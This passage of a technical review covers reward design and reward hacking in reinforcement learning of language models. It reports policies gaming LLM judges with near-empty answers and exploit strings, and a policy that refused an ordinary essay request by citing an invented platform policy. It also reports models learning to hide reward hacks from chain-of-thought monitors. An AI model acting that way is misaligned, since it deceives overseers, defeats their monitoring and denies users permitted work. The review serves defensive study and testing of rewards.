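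Gupta and Joshi report that even random rewards, which ignore the output, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule amplifies behaviors the model already has. Another is that the model was trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third is that strong models improve under almost any reward.

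Xin and colleagues turned off clipping in one run and still got an average of 55.0, so clipping can't be the main cause of their gains. Contamination clearly matters in the random-reward experiments, though. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random and incorrect rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B. A developer who wants to claim better reasoning should therefore check that gains on new problems exceed those from a format-only run.

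### Adding a judge that reads the steps

The product reward has no factor for the reasoning steps, so the natural fix is to add one. In *Judge Before Answer*, a language model sets the reasoning reward by checking whether the reasoning is coherent and relevant and whether it supports the final answer. Flawed reasoning is penalized even if the answer is right.

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to find the first invalid step in a correct solution. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. Whether a flawed output is reinforced depends on the other outputs in its group. With one sound, two flawed and five wrong outputs, the mean reward is −0.5 and each flawed output gets an advantage of +0.66. With five sound, two flawed and one wrong, the mean is 0.5 and each flawed output gets −0.66.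 Training therefore reinforces shortcuts to the correct answer while the policy is weak and penalizes them once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. Training with this reward reduced the share of flawed solutions and improved results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions. The accuracy gains are the stronger evidence, because the judge doesn't score those tests.

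The step judge works best alongside the answer check. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model trained only on step rewards often contradicted itself, even though its individual steps looked plausible.

### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

The most detailed attempt to reward sound reasoning comes from DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a model that writes mathematical proofs, for which there is usually no final answer to compare. They first trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward was

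R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is a gate that checks for two set phrases and a boxed score. The verifier's score is s′ and the mathematicians' score is s. This is the product reward with a graded comparison of the two scores in place of the judge, and it also leaves the reasoning unchecked. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that gives it 0.5 but reports a nonexistent division by zero still gets the full reward of 1. A verifier that gives every proof 0.5 earns at least 0.5 each time.

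To close the gap, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses. With these grades they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade became a third factor:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

In the example, an R_meta of 0 for the invented division by zero would cancel the reward. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

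The improvement from 0.85 to 0.96 is hard to interpret because the meta-verifier produced both scores. A verifier trained to raise its scores from the meta-verifier should score higher, whether or not its analyses have become more truthful. The meta-verifier's own training reward also combined format with the right score, so it too could have learned to give an analysis the right grade for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues don't report the mathematicians' grades for the analyses before and after this training, which would have provided an independent check.

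They then used the verifier to train the proof generator. It writes a proof Y followed by an analysis Z of its own proof, and its reward is

R = R_format(Y, Z) × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, and s′ is now the score that the generator gives itself. The self-analysis was necessary because the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The table shows how the weights work when the format is right, assuming that every accurate self-analysis gets full marks for quality.

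| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that admits its proof has failed gets a reward of 0.24, which is enough to discourage false claims of success but less than it would get for a correct proof. But if the verifier wrongly gives a bad proof a score of 1, the generator gets the highest reward by agreeing that the proof is correct.

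Mathematicians who graded the final model's best proofs credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. These scores are evidence that the method as a whole produces sound proofs, but they don't isolate the effect of R_meta, partly because the model refined its proofs in up to 16 rounds and checked each one 64 times.

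### Stronger judges and invented policies

A judge that reads a derivation usually has no reference derivation to compare it with, so its task is more like grading an essay than checking whether "180 minutes" matches "3 hours". In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind *GDPO*) studied what happens when a judge doing this kind of grading is stronger. Their judges scored answers to open-ended requests from 0 to 9, some giving only a score and others reasoning first. The policies wrote no separate reasoning, so the study doesn't test judges that grade a policy's reasoning.

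OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, scored the examples used to train the smaller Qwen3 judges and later evaluated the policies trained with those judges. When the Qwen3 judges gave only a score, every policy eventually hacked the reward. Its reward approached the maximum while its gold-standard score fell. Using larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges, both scores rose. After 700 to 1,000 steps, the gold-standard score began to climb much faster, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the answers had not improved. Asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to be successful, a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that a platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then wrote a marker for the end of the response, praised its own refusal and quoted an invented policy that banned exactly this request.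 The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected.

The trick also worked on other judges. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, just above DeepSeek-R1. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It used similar tricks, including claiming that the user had set extra requirements, which it had already met. Liu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the prompt for gpt-oss-120b to add warnings about the refusals, without success.

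Agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers hardly predicted these results. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, slightly below the 87.8 of a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score and led to ordinary reward hacking. It mattered more that the reasoning judges had learned from the gold standard's own reasoning, possibly including its blind spots. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, the policies fooled only the judge used in their training.

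Checking against a reference answer would have blocked these refusals, since a refusal contains no boxed "180 minutes". It would not catch a persuasive but invalid derivation that ends in the right number. Independent checks are also limited, as the gold-standard judge illustrates, because a second judge with the same weakness will confirm the first one's mistake.

### Penalties that make reasoning less open

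The main objection to grading the reasoning section is that developers also use it to monitor what the policy is doing. In March 2025, OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a stronger model's reasoning. Adding such a monitor to the reward improved the model's behaviour under light optimization, but with too much optimization, models learned to hide their intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

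Google reported a similar effect in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

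If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but apparently in far fewer words. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions stayed roughly constant there, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop.

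The penalty on stock phrases that Bin Tarek and Beheshti used on medical questions carries the same risk. A policy that chooses eye drops before it starts to reason can avoid the penalty by leaving out "the correct answer is".

Google's and DeepSeek's results conflict less than they seem to, because the two companies graded different text. DeepSeek's R_meta grades the analysis in the verifier's final response, and its generator reward grades the finished proof and self-analysis. Neither directly grades the reasoning that comes before the final response. Another difference is that a policy can avoid a penalty for mentioning a shortcut by not mentioning it, while a verifier can't satisfy R_meta by leaving out a flaw, because the problems it lists have to justify its score.

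Google's evidence is better on one point because it compares what the model wrote with what its solutions looked like. DeepSeek's figures for the analyses depend on the meta-verifier alone and don't show whether the ungraded reasoning became less informative. More generally, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, partly because reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write in their reasoning.

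For the product reward, it is probably safer to require a short derivation in the answer section and have a judge grade it, while leaving the reasoning section ungraded. In the pump example, the answer section would have to contain the division as well as the boxed answer. The drawback is that the policy then has more graded text to tailor to the judge. A valid derivation also doesn't prove that the policy used it to find the answer.

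Yu and colleagues rewarded the reasoning for its function instead of its wording by adding CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. This generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. A policy could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but SR still improved when they measured it with paraphrases of the question removed. However, this reward also acts on the reasoning section, and they didn't test whether the policy became less open about shortcuts.

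Their other method fine-tunes the model on worked explanations before reinforcement learning, during which the reward checks only the answer. They tested it on eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to 0, using explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini without the final answers. CIR ended at about 0.4 with 64 examples, compared with about 0.05 with none. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without the explanations to between 50 and 63% with the larger sets.

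## Testing and repairing the reward

Many of these failures are easy to find before training, when no policy has adapted to them yet. It makes sense to test the gates first, because they are short programs and each test takes seconds. The judge and the starting policy take more work to test, and some testing has to continue during the run.

### Testing the gates

A developer can write the first tests by hand. The table starts with a sound, well-formed answer to the pump question and changes one thing at a time. The gates are the strict tag count, a minimum of 20 characters of reasoning, and `box_gate`.

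| Change to the output | Gates should return | Gates return | Judge should return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The box holds "3 hours" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The box holds "18 minutes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| There is no box | 0 | 0 | no call needed |
| The reasoning mentions the opening answer tag | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The reasoning is 100 characters of filler | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The box holds "Thought process:" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

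In the last three rows, the gates wrongly reject one good solution and accept two bad outputs. The judge can't offset the gates' error in the filler case because the answer is correct.

Handwritten tests cover only the mistakes that someone has thought of. Fuzzing, a standard software testing method, generates many more by automatically altering known inputs. Ray starts with tasks whose answers are known. A program turns each task into correct and incorrect completions, for instance by removing the answer marker, adding a contradictory answer or writing a fraction as a percentage. Each completion then goes through the checker under test and a stricter one. Completions that only the stricter checker rejects are the ones worth reading, since each may point to a rule missing from the checker under test.

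Besides the arithmetic checker described earlier, Ray tested deliberately faulty checkers for tool calls (structured requests to other software) and for short programs. Over ten runs with different samples, these accepted on average 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. For tool calls, the most effective single repair was to check the values in a request as well as the presence of the required fields, which cut the wrong calls accepted from 374 to 187 out of 500. Like the unrepaired tool-call checker, G2 and G3 test only for presence.

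Rewording the test cases hardly changed the results, so the faults didn't depend on particular phrases. Ray also drew completions from a ready-made pool and, in 94 of 100 trials, found one that fooled the arithmetic checker within two tries. These figures probably exaggerate the danger for a carefully written checker, because Ray planted the bugs and no language model wrote the completions. The stricter checker rejected every wrong completion that this generator produced, but a policy may produce different ones.

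The test set also needs outputs that should pass. Ray ran 80 faulty tool calls through jsonschema, an open-source validator, and it rejected all 80 because it couldn't parse any of them. It would presumably have rejected correct calls in the same style too.

### Testing the judge and the starting policy

The judge should be tested similarly with known exploits, such as "Thought process:" and bare claims that the answer is correct. Each string should be boxed in an otherwise well-formed output so that it passes the format checks. The tests should use the same prompt and decoding settings as training. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

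The acceptance rate needs to be measured separately for each string, since Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's rate could differ from the average for its type by up to 67 points. Style needs a separate test, such as reformatting answers, as *When the Judge Gets Played* does.

The next step is to find out which accepted patterns the policy already produces, because this exposure predicts the first exploit better than the judge's errors alone. Lyu and colleagues sampled the starting policy 16 times on each of 250 problems. The test takes little compute, since these 4,000 outputs are about 5% of what one of their training runs generates. They searched only for known patterns, but a developer could instead run the whole reward on the sample and read the outputs that it accepts and a rule-based verifier rejects. Some will be correct answers in an unusual form, and the rest may include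 exploits that nobody has listed.

A clean sample doesn't rule out rare patterns. If a pattern appears in none of 4,000 outputs, its true rate could still be about 0.075%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At 256 outputs per step, the pattern would be rewarded at most 0.2 times per step, far below the 1.92 at which exploitation began in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. At 8,192 outputs per step, as in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, it could be rewarded six times per step. The 1.92 threshold may not apply to steps with more outputs, but a long run needs a larger sample.

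The sample should come from the model that enters reinforcement learning, after any fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data can introduce exploits. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, the policy never exploited a pattern that made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning data. When a pattern's share was 1.2%, the policy exploited it in 2 of 112 combinations of run and pattern, and at 4% it did so in 7 of 112. Filtering these patterns out of the data is therefore a sensible precaution. It should remove few good examples, since the detectors that Lyu and colleagues wrote flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions from two mathematics datasets.

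### Comparing the reward with an independent check

Once training starts, the reward and the outputs can't by themselves show whether the accepted answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for a record that contains every prompt, output, verdict and update. Suppose the checker gives the same verdicts in two cases, but all the accepted answers are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training is then identical in both, so no program that reads only the record can tell them apart.

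The proof assumes that the program has no other information about whether an answer is correct. Reading outputs still helps because a person can tell that "{" is not a correct answer to an arithmetic problem.

The developer needs to have a sample of outputs graded independently, and can limit it to accepted outputs because only those can contain a wrongly earned reward. Even then, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing a pattern that occurs in 0.1% of accepted outputs.

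The check should also have different weaknesses from the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, checked for exact matches with stored answers. The judge never saw those answers and used the same model as the policy. During training on school arithmetic, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%, which shows that a policy can hack its reward without becoming less accurate.

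Exact matching isn't affected by a confident tone, but it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. Rule-based verifiers also reject more correct answers as models get stronger, so a slowly widening gap between their scores and the judge's doesn't always mean the model is gaming the judge. A language model can check more forms of answer, but it may make the same mistakes as the judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used GPT-4o to reveal the collapse, but GPT-4o also accepted some near-empty answers in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

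Another way to test the reward is to compare the training judge with a panel of judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this every 25 iterations on medical and science questions, where the judge graded answers against lists of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The problem also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the score kept improving, although the panel still rejected some of the points that this judge awarded.

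On some tasks a program can grade every output exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used rules written as code to determine the right answer. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven checkers, each with a fault in a different stage of grading, and measured the gap between reward and truth at every step. Such tasks are useful for studying hacking, but a developer who has an exact checker doesn't need an LLM judge.

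Independent grades can also correct training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* adds a term to each update that makes errors found in the audit less likely and correct outputs more likely. In an experiment with a language model, this reversed a trend in which reward rose while correctness fell. The correction works only if the term outweighs the faulty reward.

### Output length and sudden jumps

Length is easy to monitor, but gaming the reward can make outputs shorter or longer. The policy that learned to write only "Thought Process:" produced much shorter outputs, while the one that learned to add headings produced longer ones. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept wrong answers because they are excessively long. An alarm should therefore respond to any abrupt change in length. It will still miss exploits of normal length, such as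 a box with two alternatives, and it will give false alarms because policies often write more as they learn to solve harder problems.

A sudden jump in reward was a good warning in two of the cases described earlier, the gibberish and the headings. But a jump can also come from a policy harmlessly learning the required format, as in the runs where most of the improvement came in the first 15 steps. Slow exploitation, as in the experiment with a small judge of Python code, may produce no jump.

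These signals show when someone needs to read the outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) did this routinely while training agents to fix software. After each stage of training, it sampled attempts that had passed the tests or matched a known exploit. It listed the recurring tricks and penalized them in the reward for the next stage. This kept the share of clean solutions higher than in training without the list, where that share could fall while the pass rate stayed high.

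This evidence is less independent than it looks, because the same monitor penalizes tricks and labels solutions as clean. A trick missing from the list improves both figures. Blocking one exploit may also just lead the policy to another, as the masking runs showed. After an alarm, returning to a checkpoint from before the divergence and repairing the judge is probably safer than banning one string and continuing training.

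### Training a judge on empty openings

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by training it to reject outputs that promise a solution but don't give one. They took 20,000 random questions from the 160,000 graded examples used to train Su and colleagues' judge. They had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question and kept only the first sentence, which typically announces what the solution needs to find. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to the original 160,000 examples and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. The added examples included none of the ten near-empty strings used in the tests.

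The table shows how often each judge accepted those strings, and how well it agreed with people on 500 real answers.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest single rate | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no special training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Same model, 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Same model, 180,000 examples (Master-RM-7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
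| Qwen2.5-32B, 180,000 examples (Master-RM-32B) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement comes from the original 160,000 examples. The added examples matter most for the worst cases, which occur on open-ended questions. They could have taught the judge to distrust short correct answers, because every first sentence was labeled wrong even if it contained the answer. The judge's agreement with people hardly changed, so this doesn't seem to have happened often.

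A judge that accepts almost none of ten strings may still accept others. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched for short strings that flip a judge's verdict, and tested the 7B Master-RM on two collections that it had not seen in training. Master-RM accepted an average of 1.0% from one collection and 1.7 to 6.7% from the other, depending on the dataset. These rates are low but well above 0.1%. The new strings are also of the same general kind as the ten, short and without an answer, so the results don't show whether Master-RM would resist invented context or a confident wrong derivation.

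### Using a judge that writes only its verdict

Evidence from actual training is more favorable to xVerify. *From Accuracy to Robustness* trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with the 3-billion-parameter version, xVerify-3B-Ia, in the hybrid verifier. The gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's grades never exceeded 0.004, or four outputs in a thousand, and it didn't grow. At step 550, the policy solved 21.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, while the best checkpoints from the other runs on this dataset solved between 15.3% and 20.4%.

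This was a single run, and it continued only about 100 steps past the point where the run with R1-Distill-Verifier went wrong. The GPT-4o check would also miss an exploit that fooled both models. Lyu and colleagues provide some further support, since the policy exploited nothing in their six runs with the half-billion-parameter xVerify.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label each of xVerify's training examples twice. People then checked the harder mathematics problems and the examples on which the two labels differed. This careful labelling may explain part of xVerify's robustness, so other models limited to YES or NO may not be as robust.

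xVerify-3B-Ia is much harder to fool than General-Verifier, but it also rejects more correct answers. It accepted 78% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had missed, compared with 86% for General-Verifier.

### Changing the prompt or taking a vote

Removing the question from the judge's prompt requires no training, and it sharply reduced the errors that Zhao and colleagues measured on mathematics. On AIME problems, both Qwen judges no longer accepted any of the ten strings. But Qwen2.5-7B still accepted "Solution" on 22.2% of the MATH problems.

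The change can also make the judge reject correct answers. If the reference answer to the medical question is "B" and the policy boxes "Ketotifen eye drops", a judge that isn't given the options can't match the two answers.

Step-by-step judging with a majority vote is harder to recommend, because its results were as inconsistent with the Llama judges as with the Qwen judges described earlier. With Llama 3 8B, it cut the acceptance rate for near-empty answers from 82.0% to 7.9% on AIME problems, but only from 79.1% to 77.9% on school arithmetic. With Llama 3 70B, the rate on school arithmetic rose from 83.4% to 96.7%.

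*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports better results from two other defences. One splits the judge's input into tokens differently, which can break up an exploit but also makes ordinary judgments worse. The other uses a second language model to detect attacks, which means running an extra model for every verdict.

### Repairing the gates

The simplest repair is the strict box gate described earlier, with no fallback to other text. It rejects correct answers that the policy left unboxed or whose box lacks a closing brace. Before training, a developer can count these rejections in the sample of policy outputs. If there are many, fine-tuning on well-formed examples is better than restoring the fallback.

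The gates should also test content. For mathematics, a minimal version looks like this:

```python
def digits(text):
    return sum(c.isdigit() for c in text)

def content_gate(reasoning, box, reference):
    if digits(reasoning) < 3:                  # no visible calculation
        return 0
    if digits(reference) and not digits(box):  # number expected, none given
        return 0
    return 1
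```

This fixes two of the three faults in the first table, because neither the filler nor `\boxed{Thought process:}` contains any digits. The good solution that mentions a tag still fails, but a policy can learn to avoid mentioning tags.

The new gate wrongly rejects some answers. The first test rejects sound arguments in words, such as a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and it would reject nearly every medical answer. The second rejects "three hours" for the pump, and π when the reference answer is 3.14159. Lyu and colleagues use a similar test for mathematical work, which also counts mathematical expressions, but their detectors flag an output only if it also matches a known exploit. Their detectors therefore flag fewer correct answers but are easier to evade.

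A policy can pass `content_gate` by copying "7,200" from the question into its filler and boxing any number. If the boxed number is wrong, only the judge can reject it.

### Checks, weaknesses and repairs

The table rates the evidence for each repair, which is usually weaker than the evidence for the problem.

| Check | Failure it prevents | Known way round it | Best-supported repair | Strength of evidence |
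|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tag once, in order | Missing, repeated or reversed sections | Reasoning after the closing tag | A limit for each question on text after the reasoning section | Moderate: one method, tested on hybrid models |
| Minimum reasoning length | An empty reasoning section | Filler, or an answer followed by a justification | A test for visible calculation | Weak: no training run isolates it |
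| Non-empty box | Grading the wrong number, or text with no marked answer | An exploit or several alternatives inside the box | No fallback, plus a test of the box's content | Moderate for removing the fallback, weak for the content test |
| Judge's verdict | Wrong answers in the right form | Symbols, empty openings, headings with invented context | A trained judge that writes only its verdict, such as xVerify | Good for known strings, weak for new styles |
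| Product of all checks | Credit for form alone | One output that passes every check | Testing the judge on outputs that pass the gates | The need follows from the arithmetic, but no training run tests the benefit |
| Independent check on a sample | Unnoticed growth of wrongly rewarded answers | Errors that the check shares with the judge | An exact match or human grading where possible | Good: it revealed hacking in several runs |
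| Grading of the steps (not in the product reward) | Correct answers from invalid reasoning | A persuasive but invalid derivation | Meta-verification | Limited: the published gain in quality comes from the meta-verifier's own scores |
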